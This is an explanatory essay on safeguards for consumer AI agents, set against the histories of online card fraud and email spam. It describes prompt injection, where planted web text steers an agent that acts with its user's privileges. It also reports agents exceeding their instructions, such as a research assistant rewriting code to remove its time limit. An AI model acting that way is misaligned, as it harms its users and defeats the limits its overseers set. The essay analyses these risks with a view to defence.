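# Will personal AI agents get safeguards before or after consumers are harmed?

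## Personal agents and the two ways of learning to make them safe

A personal agent is an AI system that acts for one consumer across that person's accounts and apps, often without approval of each step. It can read the person's mail, search the web, fill in forms, make bookings and pay, using that person's own logins and money. *We need a new ethics for a world of AI agents* (Gabriel, Keeling, Manzini et al., 2025) defines an agent in general as something that can perceive and act on its environment in a goal-directed and autonomous way.

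A chatbot can help draft a reply to a colleague's email. An agent could in theory, for example, receive the email, work out what its user might want to say and send the reply itself (Ortutay, 2026, *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy*). Such agents reached the general public in 2026. Meta launched one called Muse in September, and OpenAI made its agents, called dots, available worldwide on the ChatGPT Plus plan in December, according to the company's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*.

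Nearly everything useful a personal agent does depends on access that could also lead to its user losing money or privacy. Online card payments, email and networked computers brought similar problems, and many of the safeguards that now work for them came only after large losses. Whether personal agents will get safeguards sooner depends on what can go wrong and on how firms, banks and governments learn about it.

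### One errand and the access it needs

One everyday job OpenAI lists for dots is catching an unexpected increase in the user's internet bill and looking for a better deal. Suppose a provider emails a customer that the monthly price will rise from $50 to $65.

To notice this, the agent must be able to read the inbox. Permission to read is narrower than permission to send, and Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) describes them as separate choices for the user. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) adds that users can limit a permission to a particular task or service. Even read access exposes a lot, because an ordinary inbox holds receipts, medical letters and the password-reset messages for most of its owner's other accounts.

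Next the agent searches for other offers. This is the step where it reads large amounts of text by strangers, though it looks like the safest part of the errand because the agent needs only a browser and an internet connection, and none of the user's accounts.

To choose an offer, an agent needs information about the user, such as how fast a connection the household needs, whether they would accept a two-year contract, and how much they value a helpful support line. Brookings' *Should consumers and businesses use AI assistants?* (2025) notes that assistants need confidential information such as email, calendars, travel preferences or finances, and that some users will also have to tell them about their doctor, lawyer or accountant. Much of this builds up in conversation as the agent stores what the user mentions, and no permission screen appears when it has enough information to embarrass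 someone.

To cancel the old contract, the agent has to log in to the old provider's website. Several companies let their agents do this without the AI model handling the password. Ortiz (2026) reports in *Dots opens up* that Dots can sign in through a password manager. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Anthropic details what stops Claude Duet from going rogue* that users of Duet, a personal agent from the AI company Anthropic, type the password into a form that encrypts it and sends it straight to the browser. Both methods protect the password but do less about the session that follows, because a logged-in agent can do most of what the account allows.

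Muse can then pay the new provider through a service that generates a single-use card number, so the merchant never sees the real one. According to GeekRadar's *Meta launches Muse in the UK* (2026), connecting a shop, letting the agent read the inbox and authorising a purchase are separate permissions, and the user must approve each purchase even after granting the first two and saving a card.

Bank transfers are a harder case. Gabriel and colleagues imagine a similar errand in which the agent switches the user's mobile phone contract, then arranges to move cancellation fees out of the user's bank account. Pogorelec reports that Anthropic forbids Duet to move money between bank accounts even with the user's approval, so Duet would probably stop before the transfer.

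Much of the protection therefore depends on the user's approval, which becomes less reliable the more often the agent asks for it. Anthropic itself warns that "too many requests teach people to tap through them". Constant requests also defeat the purpose of delegating an errand, but the agent makes serious mistakes if it asks too seldom.

### Three ways an agent can hurt its user

A personal agent can make mistakes while doing a job it has permission to do. It might mistake a six-month introductory price for the permanent one and sign its user up to a contract that is more expensive than the old one. Gabriel and colleagues recall an Air Canada chatbot that mistakenly offered a customer a discounted bereavement fare in 2022; in 2024 a tribunal held the airline to the promise. The chatbot worked for the airline, which paid for the mistake. When a personal agent makes a mistake, the customer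 it works for bears the cost first, even if someone else ends up paying.

An agent can also exceed its instructions. An agent asked only to find a better deal might also cancel the existing contract, and the television package with it. Gabriel and colleagues cite an AI research assistant that faced a strict time limit and tried to rewrite the code to remove it. They also imagine a lawyer who asks an assistant to circulate a legal brief for comment, meaning only among the in-house team, and the assistant sends it to people outside the team. That example is close to plain error. A fair test is whether the user, if asked beforehand, would have called the action part of the job.

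Finally, an outsider can steer the agent. The usual method is prompt injection, which course slides from UT Austin define as untrusted input that redirects a model away from the task its user intended. Someone plants text in a web page, message or file, and the agent mistakes it for an instruction from its user. This can happen because the user's request and the contents of a web page both reach the model as text, and nothing in the text reliably shows whose instructions the model should follow. Developers train models to tell the two apart, but the training doesn't always work.

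In a harmless example of the mechanism, a user asks an agent to summarise a pancake recipe. The cook who wrote the page has added a line asking any AI that reads it to finish with a rhyme about maple syrup, and the agent ends its summary with one. The user did not ask for the rhyme and may never learn where it came from.

This does no harm because the agent could only write a summary. The same confusion becomes dangerous when an agent has more access. Sophos' *Inside the lethal trifecta* explains that the agent follows the planted instruction with its user's privileges, and the user never sees the attack. The programmer Simon Willison's term "lethal trifecta" describes an agent that can read private data, takes in untrusted content and can communicate with the outside world. A related guideline, the Agents Rule of Two, would allow an agent to do at most two of three things: handle untrusted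 input, reach sensitive systems, and change things outside itself. The internet-bill errand needs all three, because the agent has to read a private inbox, visit strangers' web pages, and make a cancellation and a payment. A designer who kept strictly to the rule would have to split up the errand or bring the user back in partway through.

The people who build these products do not expect the model to resist every such attempt. In *How We Built Safety Into Muse*, Sheasha (2026), a Meta engineer, writes that any agent of this kind will make mistakes and will sometimes be attacked through the data it reads, and that Meta therefore designed the system around Muse to limit the damage.

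Testing can predict some of the three failures better than others. An agent that misreads one price in 200 during realistic tests will probably misread prices at about that rate in use. Test results can't predict the success rate of attacks in the same way, because attackers look for whatever the tests left out and change their methods when one stops working.

### Reactive and anticipatory learning

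Learning is reactive when people adopt safeguards because losses have occurred, and anticipatory when they adopt them because they foresee losses from theory, tests or experience with earlier technologies. A bank that caps purchases by agents after a run of complaints has learned reactively. If it sets the same cap before any customer has lost money, because trials showed agents overspending, the learning is anticipatory. People disagree about which way of learning serves consumers better.

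Most safeguards mix the two, and Muse's are a good example. Meta's staff had used Muse since early 2026, handing over their inboxes and calendars, "which didn't always work out as planned", as Sheasha puts it. The company also ran simulated attacks and paid outside security researchers to report flaws. All of this came before the launch and counts as anticipation, although some of it meant fixing things that had already gone wrong for Meta's employees. On launch day Meta opened the reward programme to anyone, with up to $300,000 for a valid report and up to $130,000 for a successful prompt injection that affects one user. This lets Meta learn from failures in a product already on the market, in the hope that researchers will report them before anyone exploits them.

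A limited release works in a similar way. OpenAI first offered dots only to subscribers on its Pro plan, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, told Ortiz that a small start would help the company learn how people use them and save computing power. The one-use card number has a different kind of mixed history. It addresses an old problem, the theft of card details from merchants, and building it into agents from the outset applies a lesson learned from other people's losses.

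Near misses, in which an agent does something dangerous but causes little or no loss, fall between anticipating harm and learning from it. A safeguard adopted after a near miss counts as anticipation because it comes before serious loss, but it is based on a real event, which tends to persuade managers more than a theoretical paper does. People can learn from a near miss only if they hear about it. Gabriel and colleagues call for adversarial testing and safety certification before release, and also for industry-wide systems to report incidents and share lessons from failures.

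### Four dates and the safeguard lag

Four dates make it possible to compare technologies as different as email and bank transfers:

- the first public warning, when someone publishes a description of the harm specific enough for a firm to act on;
- mass use, when ordinary consumers in their millions have taken the technology up;
- the first widespread losses;
- the first effective safeguard, meaning a measure followed by a measured fall in losses that one can reasonably credit to it.

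The safeguard lag is the time from the first widespread losses to the first effective safeguard. The time between the warning and those losses also matters, because it is how long people had to act on foresight alone.

This example and its figures are invented. In 2001 a university group warns that thieves could spend the prepaid balances in a new parking app. The app goes on sale in 2003, and by 2004 two million drivers use it. In 2006 the operator emails every driver a warning about theft. In January 2009 it starts requiring a code from the driver's own phone before a new device can spend the balance.

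| Year (invented) | Spending through the app | Reported thefts | Thefts per $1,000 spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2003 | $200 million | $60,000 | $0.30 |
| 2004 | $500 million | $600,000 | $1.20 |
| 2005 | $900 million | $1.8 million | $2.00 |
| 2006 | $1,200 million | $3.0 million | $2.50 |
| 2007 | $1,500 million | $4.5 million | $3.00 |
| 2008 | $1,800 million | $5.4 million | $3.00 |
| 2009 | $2,000 million | $2.4 million | $1.20 |

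If losses count as widespread once thefts exceed $1 for every $1,000 spent, they became widespread in 2004, three years after the warning. The 2006 emails don't count as an effective safeguard because thefts kept rising. The codes do, because the theft rate fell by 60% in their first year while spending grew. The safeguard lag is therefore five years, from 2004 to 2009.

That estimate of the lag is uncertain. With a threshold of $1.50, losses become widespread only in 2005, and the lag shrinks to four years. But thefts may have been under-reported. If only one in four reached the operator's records, the true rate for 2003 was already $1.20, and the lag grows to six years.

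Victims under-report in every real case because they feel foolish, do not notice the loss, or see no point in complaining. Agents may make this worse, because if an agent misreads an offer and its user approves the purchase, the bank's records show an ordinary sale. Changes in reporting can also look like changes in crime. When victims gain a right to a refund, more of them report, so losses seem to jump just as protection improves.

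"Widespread" and "effective" therefore need the same thresholds for every technology. Losses are widespread once a regulator, an industry body or a large survey has recorded them across many providers or many thousands of people, so a single large theft does not qualify. A safeguard is effective if the main measure of loss, relative to use, falls for at least a year and no other explanation, such as thieves moving to a different app, fits the fall better. Where nobody has counted the money lost, the measure is the number of victims or attacks. These rules require some judgement, and a difference of a year between two lags means little.

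The yardstick is also biased against prevention. It counts a safeguard as effective only if losses fall, so one that prevented all losses from the first day would never qualify, and the last two dates would stay blank. They might equally be blank because criminals had not yet taken an interest, or because nobody was counting losses. Telling these explanations apart requires other evidence, such as a comparison of users with and without the safeguard, or a record of near misses in which it prevented a loss.

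## Card fraud in early online shopping

American shoppers had legal protection against card fraud about 25 years before they could buy much online. In October 1970 Congress capped a cardholder's loss from unauthorised use at $50, and the limit is still in the U.S. Code. If a cardholder denies a purchase, the issuer has to prove that the cardholder owes even that much. The Fair Credit Billing Act of 1974, which is often credited with the cap, mainly added a procedure for disputing billing errors.

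The 1970 law also banned issuers from sending cards to people who had not asked for them. Congress was reacting to card fraud at the time, and the law still protected online shoppers a generation later. Its liability cap meant consumers would not bear most of the loss, but it did not settle which business would bear it or whether that business could do anything about the fraud.

### Encryption against eavesdroppers

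In the mid-1990s many people feared that someone would copy a card number as it crossed the internet through computers that neither the shopper nor the shop controlled. Netscape, which made the leading web browser, developed a protocol called SSL (Secure Sockets Layer) to prevent this. At the start of a visit, the browser and the shop's server agree on a secret key and use it to encrypt everything they send each other, so an eavesdropper gets only scrambled text. Shoppers had nothing extra to install or learn. According to Datamation's *On your mark, get SET, wait!*, SSL was already in wide use when banks were still running small pilots of a more ambitious system.

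Netscape built SSL before anyone had lost much money to eavesdroppers, so it is an example of anticipatory learning, though nobody can say how much theft it prevented.

SSL protected a card number only on its way to the shop. Many shops then kept card numbers in databases, and around 2001 thieves took about a million of them from websites whose managers had not installed free security patches. A thief could also use a stolen number at an online shop over an encrypted connection. Bohm, Brown and Gladman (2000), in *Electronic Commerce*, pointed out that anyone who had handled a card in an earlier sale might know everything an online shop would ask for. SSL therefore did little to reduce the shop's risk.

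Mail-order and telephone sellers had faced the same weakness for years. The web made it more serious, especially for businesses selling downloads or database access, which had no delivery address to check.

### Who paid for a disputed purchase

Banks normally bore the loss from fraud when a customer presented a card in person, provided the shop had taken reasonable care, but the shop bore it when the customer ordered remotely. Bohm and colleagues explain that a card number alone does not show that the cardholder agreed to anything, so the bank has no basis for charging the cardholder. The banks could not manage that risk themselves and made shops bear it.

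In an invented example, a thief in 2002 uses a stolen card number to order a $300 camera from an online shop that paid $240 for it.

1. The shop asks the card issuer to approve the payment. The issuer checks that nobody has reported the card stolen and that the account has enough credit. It can't check who is typing.
2. The shop sends the camera to the address the thief gave and receives $300 through its own bank.
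3. Weeks later the cardholder sees the charge and denies making it. The issuer gives back the $300.
4. The issuer reclaims $300 from the shop's bank, which takes the money out of the shop's account. This reversal is the chargeback.
5. The shop's bank adds a fee. A reader's comment on Slashdot (2002) put the usual fee at $15, which is weak evidence but will do for an illustration.

The shop has lost $255, made up of the $240 it paid for the camera and the $15 fee. It makes $60 on each camera it sells, ignoring card-processing fees, so it must sell five more to recover. The cardholder has lost some time. The issuer has lost almost nothing, although only the issuer had a direct relationship with the cardholder and could have asked for proof of identity.

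The shop could fight the chargeback if it had evidence of delivery to the real cardholder. Otherwise it lost, even when a dishonest customer had bought something and then denied it. Many merchants seem to have learned this rule late. ClickZ's *Businesses Better Understanding Online Fraud*, which reported on a 2001 survey, treated it as progress that online businesses had a better idea of who bore the risk.

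Card networks later went beyond the $50 cap and promised American cardholders they would pay nothing for unauthorised purchases. The Consumer Bankers Association's *Agentic AI Payments* (2026) notes that the networks fund such protections through fees on merchants. Consumers probably pay some of these fees through higher prices. The paper also warns that cardholders may not have the same legal protection when an AI agent makes a mistake.

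### Why SET failed

Visa and Mastercard had foreseen much of the problem. They published rival designs for secure card payments in 1995, agreed in February 1996 to develop a joint one, and issued its specification, called SET (Secure Electronic Transaction), in 1997.

To use SET, a shopper first installed a "wallet" program and registered for a digital certificate, a file that ties a cryptographic key to a person. The shopper unlocked the wallet with a password at each purchase. The wallet then encrypted the order so that only the shop could read it, encrypted the card details so that only the shop's bank could read them, and added the shopper's digital signature.

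The Secure Electronic Transaction (SET) protocol hid the card number from the shop, so a thief who broke into the shop's database could not steal it. SET also required a digital signature, which a thief who got the number elsewhere could not produce. In *Failures of SET Implementation*, Jarupunphol and Mitchell called SET arguably the most secure way to pay by card online and explained why hardly anyone used it.

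Their explanation is mostly that SET was too difficult to use. Registering for a certificate and installing a wallet was too much for most internet users of the time, payments were slow, and setup was expensive. Sausner reported in *Security* in 1998 that SET products from different vendors did not work together and that Amazon had no plans to adopt it. Christopher Stevens, an analyst at the Aberdeen Group, told Sausner that SET's backers lacked a "good story for consumers" and that fear was helping to sell software. Visa's Steve Herz replied that risk management means taking precautions against things that could happen. The fraud Herz wanted to guard against did occur, but Stevens was right that SET's backers had not given consumers a good reason to use it.

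Consumers had little reason to make the effort, because the law already limited their losses to $50. SET might have left them worse off. Bohm and colleagues expected banks to treat a SET payment as though the customer had been present, which would make it hard for the customer to deny making it. Clarke, a consultant who wrote on electronic commerce, warned that someone who took control of a shopper's computer could spend the shopper's money and leave the shopper with no recourse.

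Merchants stood to gain most from SET, which could have relieved them of chargebacks, but they needed customers and banks to join first. David's *Cover Story* found that three of Australia's four big banks were waiting for consumer demand, while merchants said that demand would not come without the banks. In the mailing-list discussion *the limits of crypto and authentication*, a project manager who had worked on SET at the payments company CyberCash later recalled "little effort made to bribe the merchants".

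SET did better in some countries for a while. American Banker's *Victories Overseas May Revive SET in US* described joint schemes by Dutch and French banks, and support from bank groups in Germany, Spain and Japan, where disputes over online payments had become very common. This suggests banks could coordinate when disputes became serious enough. But a few years later, Jarupunphol and Mitchell wrote that SET was widely regarded as dead.

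### Merchants start checking their orders

Without SET, merchants had to guess which orders were fraudulent. CyberSource, which processed online payments, surveyed them each year about their fraud losses. According to Digital Transactions' *Special Report*, merchants put these losses at 3.6% of online revenue in the 2000 survey, 2.9% in 2002 and 1.7% in 2003. MarketingProfs' *Online Fraud Down in 2009* reported that the figure was 1.2% by 2009, the lowest in the survey's 11 years.

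The levels of fraud are uncertain because CyberSource sold anti-fraud services, 47% of its 2003 sample were its own clients, and merchants were reporting their own estimates. The research firm Gartner put fraud in 2001 at only 1.14% of online sales, or about $700 million, according to Out-Law. Gartner said that was still 19 times the rate for offline sales. The downward trend is more believable than the levels, because CyberSource asked similar questions each year.

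Total losses kept growing because online shopping grew faster than the fraud rate fell. CyberSource estimated losses of $2.8 billion for 2005, 8% more than in 2004, according to InternetNews' *Fraud Chewing E-Commerce Profits* (2005). Its estimate reached $4 billion for 2008, then fell to $3.3 billion for 2009.

The most common safeguard was address verification, in which the shop checks with the card issuer that the buyer's billing address matches the one on file. Digital Commerce 360 reported that 71% of merchants used it in 2002, up from 46% a year earlier. From the late 1990s, card networks also introduced the short security code printed on the card. Shops are not supposed to store the code after a payment, so a thief who steals a shop's database should not get it. In the 2002 survey, 29% of merchants planned to add card number checks.

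Neither check proves who the buyer is. ClearCommerce, another fraud-prevention company, found that address verification was largely ineffective on its own, because identity thieves had their victims' addresses too. So merchants also had staff review suspicious orders. In 2003 they checked 23% of all orders by hand, and most of these were legitimate. For every fraudulent order, merchants turned away up to four others on suspicion, and a falling fraud rate doesn't include the honest customers they rejected.

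### PayPal learns about chargebacks

PayPal, which let people send money by email, was more exposed to card fraud than most shops. When someone funded a payment with a stolen card, PayPal received the chargeback and was liable for the full amount.

In Stanford eCorner's *Coping with Fraud* (2004), a founder of a payment service recalls being warned that chargebacks would overwhelm the company, and having to ask what a chargeback was. None came for the first six months, and the founders concluded that people were basically good. Then the disputes started to come in. Card statements and dispute procedures take time, so a new payment service can look safe for months while fraud builds up.

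PayPal's accounts show a provision of $11.0 million for transaction losses in the whole of 2000, or 0.87% of payments. Unauthorised card use between July and October alone led to $5.7 million in chargebacks, and Mastercard fined the company for having too many of them. The founder's recollection of losing about $12 million a month to fraud in June 2000 can't be right. Losses at that rate would have been around 14% of the roughly $249 million in payments PayPal handled that quarter, while the founder put PayPal's highest fraud rate at "well above 1%".

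PayPal responded by limiting how much new users could send before verifying a bank account. It also built software called IGOR to monitor transactions, according to Commoncog's *PayPal*, and made sign-ups harder to automate. Sequoia Capital's *PayPal* credits PayPal engineer Dave Gausebeck with helping develop an early commercial version of the test that asks users to prove they are human.

PayPal's provision for losses fell to 0.42% of payments in the first nine months of 2001, about half the rate for 2000. The provision is an estimate and includes disputes with sellers as well as theft, but the drop was large and came soon after PayPal introduced new controls.

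PayPal could act quickly because it paid for the fraud and could see and block the payments itself. PayPal believed that this kind of fraud was largely why several competitors had closed or cut back their businesses. Because PayPal survived, its history makes learning from fraud after it happens look more successful than the histories of those competitors would.

### Later safeguards and their results

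In December 2004 the card networks combined their separate security rules into the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI). It requires businesses that handle cards to protect stored numbers, install security patches and test their systems, and forbids them to keep the security code after a payment. These measures directly address the theft of databases, but it is hard to separate PCI's effect from that of other safeguards that spread at the same time. The theft of card details still accounted for more than 56% of the value of remote card fraud in 2024, according to the European Banking Authority and European Central Bank's *2025 Report on Payment Fraud* (2025).

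In 2001, Visa tried again to identify the shopper with 3-D Secure, which it marketed as Verified by Visa. Mastercard followed with SecureCode. The shop's website passes the shopper to the card issuer, which asks for a password or, in later versions, a one-time code or approval in a banking app. The shopper needs no certificate or wallet.

Visa also offered to shift liability for fraudulent purchases from merchants who used the system to the card issuer. In CyberSource's 2003 survey, 57% of merchants who knew of Verified by Visa called this shift very important. But only a small minority of merchants used either system, and 52% of those with an opinion said Verified by Visa interfered with checkout.

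The invented camera shop shows why a merchant might refuse such an offer. Suppose one order in 100 is fraudulent and costs the shop $255. If 3-D Secure stopped that fraud but made five honest customers abandon their orders, the shop would lose $300 in profit to save $255. The shop might also fear losing those customers to a competitor that didn't require the extra step.

European law removed much of that choice. According to the European Banking Authority's *Joint EBA-ECB report on payment fraud* (2025), the requirement for strong customer authentication dates from 2020 and its technical standards from 2018. The payer must usually give two different kinds of proof, such as a password and a code from a phone. For a remote payment, the code works only for that amount and that payee. Payment providers can skip the check for some payments, including ones they assess as low-risk, but they are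 then liable for unauthorised transactions.

The European Banking Authority and European Central Bank found that, in 2024, card payments within the European Economic Area had twice the fraud rate without strong authentication as with it. The fraud rate was about 17 times higher than for domestic payments when the payee was outside the area, where the law may not require strong authentication.

These comparisons can't measure the effect of the rule by themselves, because payments with and without the check differ in other ways. Bank transfers show the problem clearly: those with strong authentication had *higher* fraud rates, probably because banks apply the check to riskier transfers. French card figures break the exempt payments down further. The Banque de France's *Présentation du 10e rapport annuel* (2026) gives the following rates for online card payments in 2025:

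| Type of online card payment in France | Fraud per €100,000 spent |
|---|---|
| All | €124 |
| With strong authentication | €83 |
| Exempt, but sent through 3-D Secure | €52 |
| Exempt and sent outside 3-D Secure | €305 |

Payments that issuers let through 3-D Secure without a check had less fraud than those they checked, which suggests that issuers are fairly good at recognising safe purchases when they get the information. The main problem is payments that bypass 3-D Secure. Banque de France (2026) reported that overall card fraud in France fell to a record low of €47 per €100,000 in 2025.

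The British figures are less encouraging. Findings republished by NoCash from the *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) of UK Finance, the banking industry's trade body, show that criminals took £423.5 million in 2025 by using stolen card details for remote purchases, 3% more than in 2024. Total card losses were 11% below their 2018 peak, but the number of cases was 44% higher. The consumer group Which? says that one-time codes and app checks deterred card fraudsters only briefly, and that remote cases reached a record 3.2 million in 2025. Criminals had learned to trick people into giving them the codes.

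Paying by card remotely also remains much riskier than paying in person. Across the European Economic Area in 2024, fraud accounted for 0.091% of the value of remote card payments, 13 times the 0.007% share for in-person card payments.

### How far liability explains the safeguards

The argument that liability drives security draws heavily on Ross Anderson's 1993 paper *Why Cryptosystems Fail*, which compared how American and British banks treated customers who denied making a cash machine withdrawal. American banks had to refund the money unless they could prove that the customer was committing fraud. British banks told customers that they were mistaken or lying, or that a relative must have used the card.

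Anderson cites an estimate that false claims under the American rule cost the average US bank only about $15,000 a year, and argues that the rule encouraged banks to invest in cryptography and video cameras.

The British approach also made it harder for banks to learn from complaints. Branch staff sent complaining customers away, so banks had no central record that could reveal a pattern, and dishonest employees knew they probably wouldn't be caught. In June 1992 a government minister said errors affected at most two in three million cash-machine transactions. During a lawsuit by hundreds of customers, that estimate rose in stages to one in 34,000, about 44 times the original figure. Anderson's guess was one in 10,000.

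Anderson was an expert adviser to those customers, so he had unusual access to evidence but also a side in the dispute. More seriously, his comparison includes no fraud rates for the two countries, so it shows a difference in how banks behaved but not in how much customers lost. American security was patchy too. At least 1,000 American banks ran their own processing centres, but by late 1990 only 300 of these centres had bought the tamper-resistant devices meant to protect customers' PINs. In *Re: Most People don't Think about Security* (1994), a contributor to the Cypherpunks mailing list said that American banks were merely better at covering up cash-machine fraud. The contributor gave little evidence for this claim, but Anderson's paper cannot rule it out.

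Later history also complicates the argument. British banks moved to chip-and-PIN cards in the mid-2000s, about a decade before most American banks issued chip cards, even though American law had put more of the loss on banks from the start.

Liability led online businesses to act against card fraud, but only in ways they controlled. Merchants bore the losses, so they checked addresses and reviewed orders. Card issuers could identify cardholders, but merchants couldn't make them do it, and issuers had little reason to while chargebacks passed the losses to merchants. Visa's liability shift gave merchants a reason to use 3-D Secure, but many still refused because they feared losing sales. PayPal bore the losses and controlled the payments, and it roughly halved its loss rate in about a year. Liability seems to work best when it falls on a business that can prevent the loss without driving its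 customers to a competitor.

### The four dates

| Event | Year | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| First public warning | 1997 | The SET specification addressed both stolen card numbers and theft from merchants |
| Mass use | About 1998 | Amazon alone had millions of customers |
| First widespread losses | 2000 | Merchants in CyberSource's survey reported losing 3.6% of online revenue |
| First effective safeguard | 2002 | Address checks and order screening spread, and reported losses fell from 2.9% of revenue to 1.7% the next year |

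Safeguards therefore lagged widespread losses by about two years, and the industry had about three years' warning before those losses. Both figures are rough. Losses may have been widespread before 2000, and the collapse of many internet companies in 2000 and 2001 may have lowered the fraud rate by removing careless shops. Address checks existed before 2002, but until then fewer than half of the merchants surveyed used them.

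The lag is short only if screening, a partial safeguard, is counted. Screening let shops reject suspicious orders but did not verify that the buyer was the cardholder. Europe began requiring that check for most online card payments only in 2020, 20 years after the first widespread losses and 23 years after Visa and Mastercard published a way to do it.

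## Email spam

Spam is unsolicited bulk email. Each message wastes only a few seconds of the recipient's time, so banks had no disputed charges to refund and there was no obvious business to hold liable. Mail providers fought spam mainly because their customers complained and their servers filled up.

In 1975 *On the Junk Mail Problem*, a short note by the network engineer Jon Postel, pointed out that a computer on the Arpanet, the internet's forerunner, could not refuse messages from a particular sender, so a faulty or hostile machine could swamp the others. In 1978 Gary Thuerk, a marketing manager at the computer maker DEC, emailed about 400 Arpanet users an invitation to see the company's new machines. The network's administrators complained to DEC, and few advertisers followed its example for more than a decade.

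In April 1994, two Arizona lawyers, Laurence Canter and Martha Siegel, posted an ad for their help with the American green card lottery to thousands of Usenet discussion groups. They claimed that the posts brought in more than $100,000 of business at almost no cost, and other advertisers soon tried the same thing by email.

| Year | Spam as a share of all email | Source of the estimate |
|---|---|---|
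| 2001 | 7% | Findings of the US Congress |
| 2003 | More than half | Findings of the US Congress |
| 2010 | About 89% | Symantec, a security company |
| 2012 | 69% | Symantec |
| 2015 | Just under half, in June | Symantec |
| 2024 | 47% | Kaspersky, a security company |
| 2025 | 45% | Kaspersky |

Each security company counts only the mail that passes through its own customers' systems, so small differences between these figures mean little. The figures also include spam that filters caught, and by 2010 filters caught nearly all spam.

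### How one sale in 12 million messages could pay

For years only spammers knew how often spam led to a sale. Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues (2008) measured this in *Spamalytics* by infiltrating the Storm botnet, a network of computers that criminals controlled without the owners' knowledge. Storm's operators sent instructions to the infected computers through intermediate machines. The researchers ran eight of these machines and changed the links in the spam that passed through them, so that anyone who clicked reached a harmless copy of the spammers' online pharmacy. The copy recorded attempts to buy but took no card details.

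| Stage of the pharmacy campaign, March to April 2008 | Number | Share of messages sent |
|---|---|---|
| Messages sent | 347.6 million | 100% |
| Accepted by the recipient's mail server (estimate) | 82.7 million | 23.8% |
| Visits to the pharmacy | 10,522 | 1 in 33,000 |
| Attempted purchases | 28 | 1 in 12.4 million |

The 28 orders would have brought in $2,731.88, or about $7.90 per million messages. Spammers for hire charged just under $80 per million, so hiring them for this campaign would have cost the pharmacy more than $25,000. The pharmacy would also have kept only about half the revenue, because the spammer and the business that ran the online shop usually shared it. Kanich and colleagues calculated that hired delivery would have needed to be 20 times cheaper to be profitable.

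The researchers concluded that Storm's operators were probably advertising the pharmacy themselves. The computers and bandwidth belonged to other people, so the operators' main cost was the wages of perhaps two or three good programmers. The researchers had intercepted about 1.5% of the botnet, and from this they estimated that the whole campaign brought in about $7,000 a day on average, or $9,500 a day while it was active. If Storm had sent the spam continuously, it would have brought in roughly $3.5 million a year, or $1.75 million after the pharmacy business took its half.

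The yearly figure is rough because it rests on 28 orders from one campaign. The low cost of sending explains spam better than the exact response rate does. Postal advertisers pay at least $250 per thousand letters, so the same campaign by post would have cost about $87 million. Even a charge of a thousandth of a cent per email would have exceeded Storm's revenue, but nobody could collect one.

Spam cost recipients and mail providers far more than it earned spammers. In *The Economics of Spam* (2012), Reiley and Rao estimated costs of about $20 billion a year against worldwide revenue of about $200 million. Society therefore lost $100 for every $1 a spammer made, a ratio three times as bad as that of car theft. The costs include people's wasted time, spam-prevention services, and servers with more than five times the capacity email would otherwise need. An early draft gives the $20 billion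 as the cost to the United States, but the published text, as quoted in New Statesman, gives it as the cost to the world. Any such total depends heavily on how much a few seconds of someone's time is worth, but a much lower value would still leave a very large gap between costs and revenue.

### Blocklists and statistical filters

The first coordinated defence was the blocklist, a shared database of internet addresses that had sent spam. When a computer tries to deliver mail, the receiving server looks up the sender's address in the list and can refuse the connection before reading the message. Volunteers ran the main lists, such as Spamhaus and SpamCop, and any mail server's operator could use them (Gamba, Romero and Schoenebeck, *Agentic AI*, 2026).

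Blocklists worked quickly. Kanich and colleagues checked about 41,000 of Storm's infected computers against one list and found 81% of them on it. Most of those were listed before the researchers saw them receive orders to send spam, and half of those added later were listed within an hour and a half. Once a computer was listed, its delivery rate fell at most mail domains, though many smaller domains seemed to use no effective protection.

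Spammers adapted to blocklists by sending from other people's computers, and they built large botnets to do it. Blocklists also hurt innocent senders. Some blocked whole ranges of addresses, cutting off entire regions or internet providers, which critics called "digital redlining".

Statistical filters classify a message by the words it contains. The programmer Paul Graham popularised a simple version in 2002, which learns from mail that a user has already sorted. Suppose a user gets equal amounts of spam and wanted mail, and "refinance" appears in 200 of every 1,000 spam messages but only 2 of every 1,000 wanted ones. The odds that a message containing the word is spam are then 100 to 1. If the message also contains "meeting", which is ten times as common in wanted mail, the odds drop to 10 to 1, a probability of 91%. A real filter combines many such words, and the user or provider decides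 how high the probability must be before a message goes to the junk folder.

Spammers responded by sending more messages and making each one slightly different. Because sending email costs almost nothing, a spammer can make up for a filter that stops half the messages by sending twice as many. Spam could therefore take up a growing share of the world's email while users saw less of it.

Large providers had an advantage because they could train filters on the mail of millions of users. Kanich and colleagues added their own test accounts to Storm's mailing lists to see what got through. About one pharmacy message in 15,000 reached the inbox at Gmail and one in 58,000 at Yahoo, while Hotmail let none through. A commercial filter at the researchers' own department let through about one in 760. These results come from a single campaign and are too limited to rank the providers, but they show that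 by 2008 users of the big free services saw very little of this kind of spam.

### The CAN-SPAM Act and the disconnection of McColo

In 2003, Congress passed the CAN-SPAM Act, which banned false sender information and misleading subject lines in commercial email and required senders to include a postal address and a working way to opt out. The Act let senders email people without their prior consent, and it overrode stricter state laws, including a California law that would have required consent.

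The CAN-SPAM Act gave honest marketers clear rules and gave regulators and mail providers grounds to sue violators. It did little to reduce spam, which rose from just over half of email in 2003 to about 89% in 2010. Spammers who were already breaking the law by selling counterfeit drugs through hijacked computers had no reason to follow the Act's rules, such as including a postal address.

Congress had also asked the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection regulator, to plan a "do not email" list like the one for telemarketing calls. The Commission advised against it in 2004. Spammers could use the list to find working addresses, and regulators could not enforce it while senders could easily hide their identities.

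In November 2008 spam fell by about two-thirds almost overnight. McColo, a hosting company in California, housed the servers that controlled several of the largest botnets. After the journalist Brian Krebs presented evidence of this to the two companies that connected McColo to the internet, both cut it off. The infected computers in those botnets kept running but no longer received instructions.

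The botnets' operators moved to other hosts, and by about March 2009 spam had returned to its earlier volume. Nobody doubts that the disconnection caused the fall in spam, but the fall lasted only four months, so the disconnection doesn't count as an effective safeguard under the one-year test.

### Pressure on the banks

Spammers could easily replace their hosts, so Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues looked for something harder to replace in *Click Trajectories* (2011). They collected nearly a billion web links from spam over three months in 2010, traced the businesses behind them, and placed more than 100 orders for drugs, replica watches, software and similar goods. Their card statements showed which bank had taken the money for each shop.

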